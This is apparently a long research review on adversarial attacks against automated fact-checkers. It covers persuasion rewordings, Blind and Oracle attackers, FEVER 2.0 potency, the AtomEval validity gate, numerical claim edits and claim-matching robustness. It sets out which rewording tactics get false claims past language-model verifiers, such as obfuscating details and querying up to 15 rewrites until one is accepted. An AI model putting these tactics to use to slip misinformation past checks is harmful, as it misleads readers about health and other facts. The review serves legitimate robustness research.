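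Another of their tests resembles a mild version of the tactic of adding irrelevant true statements. Each model received a short list of facts about a person or drug, one of them out of date, and had to say whether the list was accurate. Using saved search results, Luna missed the outdated fact 4.9% of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b missed it 17.4% of the time, even though it had done better than Luna on single claims under the same conditions. A model that scores well on single claims may therefore still miss a false one in longer text.

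Search also remains a weak point. Luna answered 53.6% of live-search prompts from the snippets on the results page, without opening a source. In a separate test on 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 when it had to find the evidence in a list of search results, and none when the researchers gave it the right page. An attacker who can make the search results slightly worse might exploit this, but the researchers did not test deliberate rewording.

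### Is an attacker who controls only the input realistic?

The DECEIVE-AFC paper argues that input-only attacks are more practical than attacks on evidence and cites the survey by Liu and colleagues, but the survey's main text doesn't rank the two this way.

Practising on a surrogate solves some of the problems that CAMOUFLAGE's attacker faces on social media. The seller's failed attempts stay private, the platform sees no suspicious run of near-identical posts, and the number of attempts depends only on the seller's budget. The seller also doesn't need to know in advance which verifier a reader will use, though the success rate may vary a lot between verifiers. However, the seller gets no warning if the finished post fails.

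Control of the input is still a strong assumption. *Holmes* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with the same first author, instead assumes that the attacker spreads false posts to mislead the public, while the defender gathers evidence and checks them. That attacker chooses what to publish but is not guaranteed any control over the text that reaches the verifier.

The seller is in the same position, and practising on the surrogate is wasted if customers ask about the claim in their own words. The experiment gave the rewrites directly to HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME, so its success rates apply only when the fact-checker receives the rewrite word for word. A platform that automatically checks every post comes closest to these conditions, because it receives the seller's exact text.

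## Persuasive rewording: choosing blindly or with access to the verifier

CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC keep rewriting a claim until an attempt works, so their success rates reflect both the wording and the number of tries. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by preparing a fixed set of rewordings for each claim, then comparing an attacker who picks one at random with an attacker who sees how the verifier responds to all of them. Both attackers have complete control over the wording, and the verifier judges the text as written, so *T*(*x*) = *x* and *N*(*x*) = *x*.

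### Twenty-three techniques, fifteen kept

The rewordings use 23 persuasion techniques from research on propaganda, such as slogans, name-calling and appeals to authority. An appeal to popularity might turn the flu claim into "Everyone knows that antibiotics cure the flu." Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reworded every claim once with each technique, under instructions to add no facts and stay within 20% of the original length.

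Leite and colleagues required a rewrite to keep the original claim's correct label but not its meaning, because some techniques, such as changing the subject, alter the meaning by design. To test this, an annotator read 30 rewrites per technique (690 in all) next to the evidence, without seeing the original claims, and marked each one true, false or unverifiable. A technique stayed in if more than 80% of its sample kept the original label. Eight techniques failed, with appeals to fear doing worst at 7%.

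The test set contains 6,666 claims from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, a related dataset whose claims are longer and whose evidence includes tables and lists. The main verifier is RoBERTa, which was a poor surrogate in the CAMOUFLAGE experiment but this time was trained to compare claims with evidence. Leite and colleagues trained two larger open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in the same way. All three can answer only "true" or "false".

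For the main results, each verifier receives *gold evidence*, the passages that human annotators selected for the claim. Search failures therefore can't affect the verdict, which favors the verifier. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Leite and colleagues measure retrieval separately, so they have no success rate for the whole pipeline.

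### Blind and Oracle attackers

The *Blind attacker* applies one of the 15 techniques at random and never queries the verifier. The *Oracle attacker* sees the verifier's probability score for all 15 versions of the claim and submits the version that moves the score furthest towards the wrong answer.

With gold evidence, the Blind attacker lowers accuracy by up to 17.9 points on FEVER and 16.8 points on FEVEROUS. Six simpler attacks, including typos, synonyms and neutral paraphrasing, lower accuracy on FEVER by at most 10 points. The Oracle attacker reduces accuracy on FEVER to between 0.127 and 0.164, depending on the verifier, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

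Those totals hide a large difference between evasion and sabotage. The table gives attack success rates against the main verifier with gold evidence.

| | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, evasion | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| Blind, sabotage | 39.2% | 44.9% |
| Oracle, evasion | 75.9% | 43.4% |
| Oracle, sabotage | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Most of the Blind attacker's effect is sabotage, which doesn't help the antibiotics seller. One likely reason is that rhetoric adds material the evidence doesn't confirm. If a true claim about an album is reworded as a claim about what all true music fans must recognize, a verifier that has no "not enough information" label may well label it "false".

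The 75.9% evasion rate is probably too high. Half of the FEVER test claims are true, and the Oracle attacker makes the verifier label as false every true claim it initially judged correctly. At an accuracy of 0.164, the verifier therefore still catches about a third of the false claims, so the evasion rate is about 65%. The same calculation for FEVEROUS agrees with the published 43.4%.

### Vagueness beats rhetoric

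The next table shows the techniques that evade the main verifier most often, with Loaded Language (emotionally charged wording) for comparison. The retrieval columns give the percentage-point drop in recall for BM25, a keyword search. Recall here is the share of the needed Wikipedia pages among the top five results. The last column gives the share of sampled rewrites that lost their original label.

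| Technique | Evasion, FEVER | Evasion, FEVEROUS | Recall drop, FEVER | Recall drop, FEVEROUS | Lost label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 38% | 15% | 52.8 | 55.5 | 6.7% |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 8.7 | 2.9 | 3.3% |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29.4 | 28.8 | 10.0% |
| Appeal to Values | 11% | 4% | 27.1 | 31.4 | 6.7% |
| Flag Waving | 10% | 6% | 16.4 | 11.9 | 6.7% |
| Loaded Language | 4% | 3% | 14.4 | 3.9 | 10.0% |

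Obfuscation replaces specific details with vague ones. For example, one false claim is that the Malaysian plover incubates its eggs for 50 days. The rewrite gives the period as roughly a month and a half and calls the bird only "the species". The period in the evidence is about 30 days, so the rewrite is still false, but the contradiction is less obvious and a search can't use the bird's name. Repetition instead duplicates a harmless part of the claim, which may draw the verifier's attention away from the false part, but it keeps the keywords, so retrieval is barely worse.

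Emotional language and attacks on someone's reputation almost never get a false claim past a verifier that has the evidence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for AI models that judge answers to questions about images. Across 41 techniques for writing misleading explanations, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not predict how far the models' performance fell.

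Extra length doesn't explain the results either. The persuasive versions are only 1.4 tokens (words or word fragments) longer on average, and Obfuscation makes claims slightly shorter. Changing the subject adds the most text, about 10 tokens, but achieves only 1% evasion. This suggests that length isn't the main reason for CAMOUFLAGE's success, though CAMOUFLAGE attacked verifiers that had to find their own evidence.

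Rhetoric may still persuade readers, but not reliably. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) reworded FEVER and FEVEROUS claims in five styles and collected 2,400 human judgments. Style affected how often people accepted false claims. People who knew the topic well accepted the plain, emotional and prestige versions significantly more often than chance, but not the authoritative or sensationalist versions.

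Averaged over all 15 techniques, the Blind attacker lowers BM25's recall by 17.4 points on FEVER and 15.9 on FEVEROUS. Contriever, which compares meanings instead of keywords, loses 8.0 and 12.1 points. With the rewording of each claim that hurts retrieval most, neither method finds more than 9% of the needed pages on either dataset. To choose that rewording, an attacker would have to know which pages the search returned, and many verifiers don't reveal this. Both methods also use the claim itself as the query, which many newer verifiers don't do.

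### The arithmetic of fifteen tries

Suppose that each rewrite succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* rewrites succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 15, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96.5%. A verifier could withstand 80% of rewrites and still fail on at least one of the 15 for almost every claim.

Independence is unrealistic because all 15 rewrites share the same claim, evidence and verifier. Some claims contradict their evidence so plainly that no wording will help. Suppose half of all claims are immune and each rewrite of the others has a 40% chance of success. The average success rate per rewrite is still 20%, but at least one rewrite now succeeds on only about 50% of claims. If success depended only on the claim, that figure would be 20%, and the Oracle attacker would have no advantage over one choosing blindly.

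The real techniques also differ in strength. If they succeeded independently, the 15 published evasion rates would combine to about 74% for FEVER and 57% for FEVEROUS. The Oracle attacker's 43.4% on FEVEROUS is well below the combined rate, as expected if the same claims resist many techniques. Its published 75.9% on FEVER is slightly above the combined rate, which is another reason to prefer the estimate of 65%.

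The attacker doesn't need probability scores to reach these rates. The Oracle attacker succeeds whenever at least one of the 15 versions fools the verifier, so someone who sees only "true" or "false" can submit them one by one and stop at the first wrong verdict. This takes at most 15 queries, compared with CAMOUFLAGE's ten, and requires no skill in revising failed attempts. An attacker who can't query the verifier can also beat the Blind attacker by always using Obfuscation, which raises evasion on FEVER from 7% to 38%.

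Language models show a similar gap between average and worst wording even without an attacker. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a general benchmark and checked by hand that they were fluent and equivalent. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2 on average across the original requests and their paraphrases, but 9.4 when only the worst wording of each request counted. The worst wordings differed between models, with almost no overlap across all seven tested. The seller therefore can't assume that the worst version for a surrogate is also the worst for the target. Leite and colleagues' Oracle attacker uses the target's own scores to choose, so its success rates don't measure transfer.

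### Are the Oracle attacker's picks still valid?

About 9.8% of the sampled rewrites from the 15 retained techniques lost their original label. Most of these had become unverifiable, and 1.6% of the sample had switched between true and false. At the 9.8% rate, each claim would have an average of about 1.5 invalid rewrites among its 15. If invalid rewrites occurred independently, roughly 79% of claims would have at least one.

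A random sample measures how often the Blind attacker submits an invalid rewrite. The Oracle attacker selects rewrites that produce wrong verdicts, which favors invalid ones, as it does in CAMOUFLAGE. Leite and colleagues report no separate check of the rewrites the Oracle attacker chose. They also did not remove individual invalid rewrites, since the 80% rule applies to whole techniques. De Lima and colleagues had a second model check every rewrite and discarded the 8% that failed, though that model was small too.

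The invalid share is larger than the Blind attacker's evasion rate, so invalid rewrites could in principle account for all of that evasion. The results for individual techniques make this very unlikely on FEVER. Obfuscation evades the verifier 38% of the time, but only 2 of its 30 sampled rewrites lost their label. Even if every such rewrite fooled the verifier, valid ones would still succeed on about 31% of claims. The Oracle attacker's valid evasion rate on FEVER is therefore probably between 31% and the published 76%. The same reasoning gives a range of about 8% to 43% for FEVEROUS. These ranges are rough because 30 rewrites per technique is a small sample that mixes both datasets and both labels.

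They also depend on one annotator's verdict for each rewrite. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, had several people judge whether sections of Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it, or did neither. Agreement was modest (Fleiss' kappa of 0.361). Disputes about whether a section settled the claim outnumbered disputes between "supported" and "refuted" by about five to one. Vague rewrites are open to the first kind of dispute. For example, the flu claim might become "Common medicines can help with seasonal illness", which is true but no longer mentions antibiotics or flu. Checking the Oracle attacker's picks proposition by proposition, as *AtomEval* does, would catch a change like that.

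### Small verifiers and current models

Leite and colleagues used small open models because companies retire commercial ones or change them without notice, and because most research groups can't afford to run larger ones. The results show that the weakness occurs in more than one design, and even without training on the benchmarks. Llama-3-8B without that training scored 89.3% on FEVER with gold evidence, 77.1% against the Blind attacker and 15.3% against the Oracle attacker. But none of these verifiers can search again or decline to give a verdict, and all are much weaker than the models people now use to check claims.

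In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on true claims whose numbers they had altered. The model also had gold evidence. It rejected 92.7% of the claims that paired a wrong number with the word "about", so the plover's month and a half might not have fooled it. It rejected only 17.0% of the claims in which symbols hid the number. Aarnes and Setty count these claims as false, although "not enough information" would be a fairer label. Still, the result suggests that stronger models may also accept a claim with its key detail missing.

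Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested 11 newer open models on claims about tables and figures in scientific papers. Ordinary rewriting by a language model rarely changed their accuracy significantly. A more cautious tone made false claims look better supported to all 11 models, by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Rewriting claims to impress reviewers tended to make true claims look less supported, as did the sabotage in Leite and colleagues' experiment. The shifts were small, but each model saw only one rewrite of each kind, so the results show the effect of an average rewrite, not the worst of many. Leite and colleagues have released their code, and repeating the Oracle attack on a current verifier would take 15 queries per claim.

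## Whether a reworded claim is still the same claim: FEVER 2.0 and AtomEval

A verifier that answers "true" to a reworded false claim has made an error only if the new wording is still false. CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC filter their rewrites for this reason, and Leite and colleagues checked a sample of theirs, but doubts remain about the rewrites that fooled the verifiers. Liu and colleagues note that studies don't consistently report whether an attack preserves meaning. Researchers have had a way to penalize faulty attacks since 2019, when a public competition adopted one.

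### FEVER 2.0 and potency

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition with three phases. Builders submitted verifiers trained on FEVER, breakers wrote claims to fool them, and fixers used those claims to improve the verifiers. Breakers could submit up to 1,000 new claims, split equally between Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information. They could also test 50 claims on eight verifiers twice a day, but saw only each verifier's overall score.

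The organisers read every submitted claim and decided whether it was grammatical, had the right label and followed the guidelines. The share that passed is the correctness rate, *c*. An attack's *potency* is

potency = *c* × average of (1 − FEVER score) across all verifiers

The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a verifier gives the right label and, unless that label is Not Enough Information, finds a full set of evidence. Potency therefore counts failed searches for evidence as well as wrong labels. On one group of nine claims, the verifiers chose the right label 43% of the time on average but never found all the evidence, so their FEVER score was zero.

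*DeSePtion* (2020), a paper by one of the competing teams, gives the scores before and after the adjustment. The claims in Kim and Allan (2019), *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, caused an average error rate of 79.66%, but only 64.71% were correct, so their potency was 0.7966 × 0.6471, or about 51.5%. The DeSePtion team's claims caused a lower error rate (68.51%), but 81.44% were correct, so their potency was higher, at about 55.8%.

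The adjustment can be much larger for automatic attacks. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested a paraphrasing program that caused a 65.64% error rate, the highest of any attack they compared. But only 34.0% of a sample of its claims were correct, because it often replaced names with pronouns or chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Its potency was therefore 22.32%, about half the 43.46% for unmodified FEVER claims. The unmodified claims scored that high because the verifiers make many mistakes without any attack.

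Multiplying the two rates assumes that correct and faulty claims cause errors equally often. That is unlikely, because a verifier that classifies a mislabeled claim correctly is counted as wrong. Out of 100 paraphrases, about 66 caused errors and 66 were faulty. These could be almost entirely the same claims, so the number of genuine successes could be anywhere from about zero to 34. Narrowing that range requires checking the individual claims that caused errors.

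### A correct label is not enough

An edit can keep a claim's label or change it. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) illustrates this with the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, which Peter Yates directed. Rearranging the sentence is a *label-preserving* edit because the claim remains false, while inserting "not" is a *label-changing* edit because it makes the claim true. FEVER 2.0 allowed both kinds, provided the breaker labeled the new claim correctly.

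An attacker who wants to spread a particular false claim has to preserve the claim itself when rewording it, not just its label. "Antibiotics cure measles" has the same label as "Antibiotics cure the flu", because viruses cause both diseases. A verifier that accepts the measles claim has made an error, but the antibiotics seller still has no approved claim about flu. Leite and colleagues required only that a rewrite keep the original label, while *AtomEval* requires it to keep the original false claim.

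### How AtomEval tests a rewrite

The paper's main example is the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The evidence describes it as a 2007 American film.

First, a language model splits the claim into *atoms*, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect whether it is true. Here the subject is *Reign Over Me*, the relation is "is", the object is "an American film" and the modifier is "made in 2010". Modifiers can also be places, quantities, negation and words such as "only". A longer claim may contain several atoms.

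Next, a program turns each atom back into a sentence, and a second model tests whether that sentence follows from the rewrite. Fixed rules also check details such as dates and quantities. The rewrite passes this *gate* only if it keeps every atom from the original, though it may use different words and add new facts.

Finally, the program calculates two success rates. Let *N* be the number of claims the verifier initially judged correctly. For each claim, let *F* be 1 if the rewrite changes the verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and let *H* be 1 if the rewrite passes the gate and 0 if it fails. Then

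ASR = (sum of *F*) / *N*

VASR = (sum of *F* × *H*) / *N*

VASR is the *validity-aware attack success rate*. The open model Mistral-7B rewrote the film claim to give the year as 2007, adding that some insiders claim filming took place in 2005. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept 2010 and attributed it to insider reports. Both rewrites changed the verdict, so *F* = 1 for each, but Mistral's corrected the false year, so *H* = 0 for that rewrite. With only these two attempts, ASR would be 100% and VASR 50%.

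It is debatable whether even the GPT-4.1 rewrite keeps the original claim. It describes what insider reports have indicated, so read strictly, it asserts only that those reports exist, a flaw it shares with some CAMOUFLAGE rewrites. But GPT-4.1 also wrote that the film "was in fact" made in 2010, which makes the sentence sound more like a direct assertion.

The test checks only whether the original claim follows from the rewrite. For false claims, this is the right direction, because a rewrite that implies a false claim must itself be false, whatever else it says. DECEIVE-AFC's stricter check also requires the rewrite to follow from the original, which rules out added facts.

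The one-way test would not work for sabotage. "Antibiotics do not work against flu viruses, but they cure measles" contains a true claim and would pass the test, but a verifier would correctly reject it. A test for sabotage would have to check that the rewrite follows from the original. *AtomEval* avoids this problem by using only false claims, so its success rates measure only evasion.

### Results on 4,000 rewrites

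The developers drew 400 refuted claims from FEVER. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim once for each of five attack families, producing 4,000 rewrites. Both models had the evidence but no feedback from the verifiers. The targets were two small verifiers trained on FEVER, one based on Gemma-7B and the other on BERT, an older language model. The Gemma verifier classified 375 of the original claims correctly, and the BERT verifier 331.

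The five families work as follows:

- *Colloquial* rewrites use conversational language or different vocabulary.
- *Complex* rewrites, modeled on the DeSePtion team's attacks, add further statements, reasoning about dates or ambiguous names.
- *Fact mixing* blends in facts from other contexts.
- *Omission* removes or weakens details.
- *Unsupported addition* inserts a plausible detail that the evidence doesn't mention.

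Each cell in the table gives ASR followed by VASR, in percent.

| Attack family | GPT-4.1 against Gemma | Mistral against Gemma | GPT-4.1 against BERT | Mistral against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial | 17.07 → 2.40 | 40.53 → 4.80 | 12.69 → 10.27 | 25.68 → 9.67 |
| Complex | 8.00 → 7.47 | 68.27 → 8.80 | 57.10 → 51.66 | 90.03 → 15.11 |
| Fact mixing | 16.53 → 8.27 | 37.07 → 4.27 | 31.12 → 13.29 | 58.61 → 14.20 |
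| Omission | 41.07 → 2.13 | 78.40 → 0.27 | 25.08 → 1.51 | 49.85 → 0.00 |
| Unsupported addition | 2.93 → 2.93 | 41.87 → 6.67 | 11.18 → 11.18 | 38.97 → 12.69 |

Across both verifiers, the attacks changed 2,644 verdicts, but only 642 of those successes (24%) passed the gate. The share was 49% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for Mistral. Mistral had the higher ASR in all ten comparisons between the two models, but each had the higher VASR in five.

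Mistral's rewrites often made false claims true by accident. One of the false claims is that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. Mistral's colloquial version calls it "a telly show, mate", which is true, so the verifier was right to stop refuting it. GPT-4.1's complex version still calls it a desk but mentions that it shares its name with a television series. The verifier wrongly stopped refuting that version too, and it passed the gate.

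The omission results are the most dramatic, partly because of the experiment's design. Mistral's omission rewrites changed 294 of Gemma's verdicts, but only one of those rewrites passed the gate. An attack that removes details will almost always fail a test that requires every detail to survive. Some of the earlier omission attacks that inspired this family removed information from the evidence instead, which leaves the claim intact. The verifiers also seem to have had no option to answer "not enough information", since their training data contained only Supported and Refuted claims. About 72% of those claims were Supported, which may have inclined the verifiers to accept a vague claim that the evidence didn't settle.

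Valid attacks can still be effective. After the validity check, GPT-4.1's complex rewrites fooled BERT 51.66% of the time and Gemma 7.47% of the time. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback could therefore get about half of these false claims past BERT, the weaker verifier.

Filtering by similarity score would not have caught most of GPT-4.1's invalid rewrites. When the developers kept only successes that scored at least 0.65 on a version of MPNet, the model that CAMOUFLAGE uses with a threshold of 0.61, the success rate of GPT-4.1's omission attack on Gemma fell only from 41.07% to 40.27%. CAMOUFLAGE's filter is stronger because it has three other checks, but its similarity threshold probably contributes little when a rewrite drops or changes one crucial detail.

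### How often the gate is wrong

Two experts judged a sample of 400 rewrites, 40 for each combination of model and attack family. Their agreement before discussion was high (a kappa of 0.84), and the gate matched their final judgment 87.5% of the time. The published rates imply that the gate passed 210 rewrites, 40 of them wrongly, and rejected 190, 10 of them wrongly. When the developers skipped the atoms and had a model judge whole sentences, agreement with the experts fell to 69.5%.

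The gate is more often too lenient than too strict, so VASR is probably somewhat too high. The size of the error must vary between attack families, because the gate passed 18% of the rewrites in the sample that the experts considered invalid, but only one of the 294 successes from Mistral's omission attack on Gemma. It probably makes more mistakes when a rewrite keeps most of the original and alters it subtly.

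The sample also supports the suspicion that choosing rewrites by their success, as CAMOUFLAGE and the Oracle attacker do, favors invalid ones. The gate passed 52.5% of the sample, which represents all 4,000 rewrites, but only 24% of the successful rewrites.

In a small follow-up experiment, GPT-4.1 repaired 40 invalid successes by restoring whatever the rewording had lost from the original claim. All 40 then passed the gate, but only 9 still fooled the verifier. Most of these attacks had probably worked because they changed the claim. The repairs also altered the wording, which may account for some of the drop.

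*AtomEval* has been tested only on short English claims with fixed evidence. A social media post that implies its claim, or spreads it over several sentences, would be harder to split into atoms.

### Edits that should change the verdict

An attacker can also start with a true claim and make it false. US unemployment was 3.5% in February 2020, so changing the figure to "six percent" creates a false claim that otherwise looks sound. The verifier should change its verdict from "true" to "false". Counting every changed verdict as a successful attack would penalize the verifier for catching the edit.

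Aarnes and Setty tested both kinds of edit on claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims that contain numbers. They wrote numbers out in words, added "about" or replaced exact figures with ranges, and for each edit they made one version that preserved the value and one that changed it. For example, "3.5%" became either "three point five percent" or "thirty-five percent". They also substituted a random number, reversed the number's sign or hid it behind symbols, and labeled every resulting claim false.

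The table shows accuracy on claims that were true before editing. All the models had gold evidence.

| Model | Unedited | Edits that keep the claim true | Edits that make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.35% | 84.92% | 62.80% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 95.83% | 95.78% | 8.65% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited and edited claims | 93.18% | 91.38% | 97.67% |
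| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.12% | 80.28% | 73.96% |

After training on unedited claims alone, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 5.6% to 12.5% on the six label-changing edits. A test with only label-preserving edits would have made it look almost perfectly robust, because it kept answering "true" whether or not the number was right. Adversarial fine-tuning, which adds edited claims to the training data, raised its scores to between 96% and 100%, but lowered its accuracy on claims that remained true by a few points.

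Training can also make a model reject true claims. One version, whose only edited training examples had random numbers, caught 97.7% of new random substitutions but accepted only 18.4% of true claims in which a correct range had replaced the exact figure. It had apparently learned to reject altered numbers whether or not they were wrong, so a robustness test needs both edits that make a claim false and edits that keep it true.

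The adversarially trained model's advantage over GPT-5.4 Pro is smaller than it looks. Many of GPT-5.4 Pro's errors were on claims with hidden numbers, where "false" is a questionable label. Without those claims, its accuracy would be roughly 88%, compared with about 97% for the trained model.

The training also did not teach the model to compare numbers in general. Aarnes and Setty also used VitaminC, a dataset in which the claim stays the same and the evidence changes. The adversarially trained model scored 78.35% on it, well below the 90.96% scored by the model without the extra training. For instance, it accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. Training on both datasets raised accuracy to about 98% on each, so one model can learn both skills, but it needs examples of both.

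### When a vaguer claim still misleads

The gate rejects some rewrites that are still false. GPT-4.1 changed the claim that *Danger UXB* is a desk to say that it is "a piece of furniture". *Danger UXB* is a television series, so the label is unchanged, but the gate rejects the rewrite because a piece of furniture need not be a desk. The verifier wasn't fooled. If it had accepted this false claim, ASR would have counted a success and VASR would not.

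This affects how to interpret the results of Leite and colleagues, whose most effective evasion technique was Obfuscation. Most of the Obfuscation rewrites in their sample kept their label, but many, including the one about the Malaysian plover, would probably fail the gate. The same attack could therefore have a high success rate under one definition of validity and a low one under the other.

In FEVER 2.0, Kim and Allan's attacks included vague and hedged statements, and the annotators rejected some of the team's attack types for breaking the guidelines. Claims in the competition had to have one clear label, which vague claims often lack, but an attacker can use claims without one.

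The antibiotics seller cares about what customers end up believing. "Antibiotics help people get over the flu" is weaker than the original claim and would fail the gate, but it is still false and might sell just as many pills. "Many people feel better within days of taking antibiotics for the flu" may even be true, because most people recover from flu anyway. A verifier could then be correct to call it true, yet readers may still conclude that the antibiotics worked.

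Counting all such rewrites as successful attacks would penalize verifiers for accepting true statements, but discarding them all would miss a tactic that could mislead people. Researchers could report three groups separately: rewrites that keep the original claim, those that are vaguer but still false, and those that are true but misleading. To identify the misleading ones, they would have to show the rewrites to readers and then ask them, for example, whether antibiotics cure the flu.

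## Claims that other people edit before they reach a verifier

After the antibiotics seller publishes the flu claim, other people change it. One customer shortens the post, another translates it, and a third replaces "antibiotics" with "amoxicillin". The seller worded *x*, but a platform trying to label the claim receives many versions of *T*(*x*) worded by other people.

Fact-checkers can't investigate every version separately, so they and the platforms use *claim matching*, which means finding an existing fact-check that answers a new post. If matching works, one fact-check can supply a warning for every version of the flu claim. Any version that matching misses carries no warning until somebody checks it from scratch, and that delay may be enough for the seller.

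Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, analyzed 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages. Fact-checkers had examined 11.7% of the claims more than once, and a third of these repeated claims appeared in more than one language. Claims drifted gradually over time and changed more when they crossed languages. The evidence of drift is indirect, because the dataset sometimes uses a fact-check's headline in place of the claim, so some of the drift may come from the fact-checkers. The researchers also grouped claims by similarity, so they would have missed versions that had changed too much.

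### How claim matching works

Claim matching relies on an *embedding model*, such as the MPNet model in CAMOUFLAGE's meaning check, to turn texts into lists of numbers. The platform converts all its fact-checks in advance. When a new post arrives, the software converts it too and picks, say, the 50 fact-checks with the most similar lists. A slower and usually more accurate model, the *reranker*, then compares the post with each of the 50 and ranks them. It can't recover a fact-check that wasn't among those 50.

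Researchers usually score matching by *mean average precision* (MAP). If a post has one correct fact-check, its score is 1 divided by that fact-check's rank, so a rank of 4 gives 0.25. MAP@20 is the average of these scores over all posts, with a score of 0 when the correct fact-check is not in the top 20.

A match identifies a relevant fact-check but doesn't show whether the new post is true. "Antibiotics don't cure the flu" should match the same article as the seller's claim. A platform that copied the "false" label onto every match would put a warning on sound advice.

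### Fourteen ways to edit a claim

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested how well matching copes with the edits that ordinary users make. They drew up six types of edit from fact-checking practice and earlier research on social media:

- *Casing* changes the capitalization, up to putting the whole claim in capitals.
- *Typos* include spelling mistakes, slang and abbreviations.
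- *Negation* adds one or two negatives, as people do when they argue against a claim.
- *Entity replacement* swaps one name or all names, for example by using a nickname or by turning a Harvard study into an Oxford study for a different audience.
- *Language-model rewrites* rephrase the whole claim.
- *Dialect changes* put it into African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois.

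The first five types each have a light and a heavy version, which makes 14 edits with the four dialects.

The types of edit come from real behavior, but a simple program changed the capitals and GPT-4o wrote all the other edits. A second GPT-4o instance discarded edits that no longer fitted the fact-check, changed the main claim or didn't sound like a social media post. Three of the researchers reviewed 60 edits and found that all the ones this checker had accepted were valid. But it had accepted only about 56% of the edits they considered valid, so the test may leave out many of the messier versions that people write.

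The review didn't cover negation, where validity is most doubtful. One original claim is that Covid-19 is only as deadly as seasonal flu. The version with two negatives is that Covid-19 is not less deadly than flu, which is true. The fact-check of the original is still relevant, but its verdict doesn't apply to the new version.

### What the edits do to matching

The researchers tested 12 retrievers: the keyword search BM25 and 11 embedding models. The table shows results for three of the embedding models, which had to match 202 tweets to short fact-checked claims from a set of 14,231. MPNet is small and widely used, Sentence-T5 is about three times as large, and NV-Embed is built from a language model about 60 times MPNet's size. Each cell gives the change in MAP@20, in percentage points, before and after reranking.

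| Edit | MPNet | Sentence-T5 (large) | NV-Embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 → +0.1 | −9.9 → −4.8 | −0.6 → +0.4 |
| Heavy typos | −8.4 → −4.7 | −5.4 → −2.0 | 0.0 → −1.2 |
| One negative | +0.2 → −6.7 | −27.2 → −18.5 | −0.5 → −7.6 |
| All names replaced | −9.8 → −1.3 | −5.4 → −1.5 | −0.3 → 0.0 |
| Heavy language-model rewrite | +1.8 → −1.7 | +1.7 → 0.0 | −0.2 → −0.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −8.5 → −6.3 | −3.2 → −4.0 | −0.9 → −1.3 |

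With so few tweets, differences of a point or two mean little. The larger losses often have a specific cause. Capitalization affects only models that treat "Flu" and "FLU" as different words. DistilRoBERTa, a small model, was the worst affected, losing 35.4 points, or 25.5 after reranking. A platform could prevent this by standardizing the capitals. Magomere and colleagues suggest that Sentence-T5 does badly on negation because it was trained to separate sentences that contradict each other. That training is useful for many tasks, but here a claim and its negation need the same fact-check.

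Reranking recovers most of the performance lost when names in a claim are replaced, but it worsens performance on negated claims for MPNet and NV-Embed. A single negation had almost no effect on NV-Embed's performance until its results were reranked.

On a second dataset, the software had to match tweets with 59,951 full fact-check articles. Replacing every name lowered scores after reranking for all 12 retrievers, by 3.9 to 19.3 points. Even NV-Embed, a large embedding model, lost 11.7 points. Some of these edits arguably create a new claim, since a fact-check of a Harvard study may not apply to an Oxford one.

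Rewriting by a language model did surprisingly little harm. On the first dataset, before reranking, it improved the scores of several small models by up to 5.3 points. Magomere and colleagues compare it to query rewriting, a standard way to improve search results. A user who asks a chatbot to polish a post may make the post easier to match. CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC also use language-model rewrites, but they generate new ones until one works.

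### How far the fixes help

Magomere and colleagues tried three fixes on MPNet. They trained it on 1,195 tweets paired with the right fact-checks and on about 71,000 pairs of differently edited versions of the same claim. They also used *claim normalisation*, in which GPT-4o restates each post as a short, standard claim before the search.

Training the model on matched tweets raised its MAP@20 from 0.76 to 0.90 on unedited tweets, but only from 0.68 to 0.77 on tweets with typos, so typos lowered its score by 0.13 after training, compared with 0.08 before. Adding claim normalisation brought its scores on both sets to 0.89. NV-Embed scored 0.98 on both without any fix, though it is slower and needs more storage.

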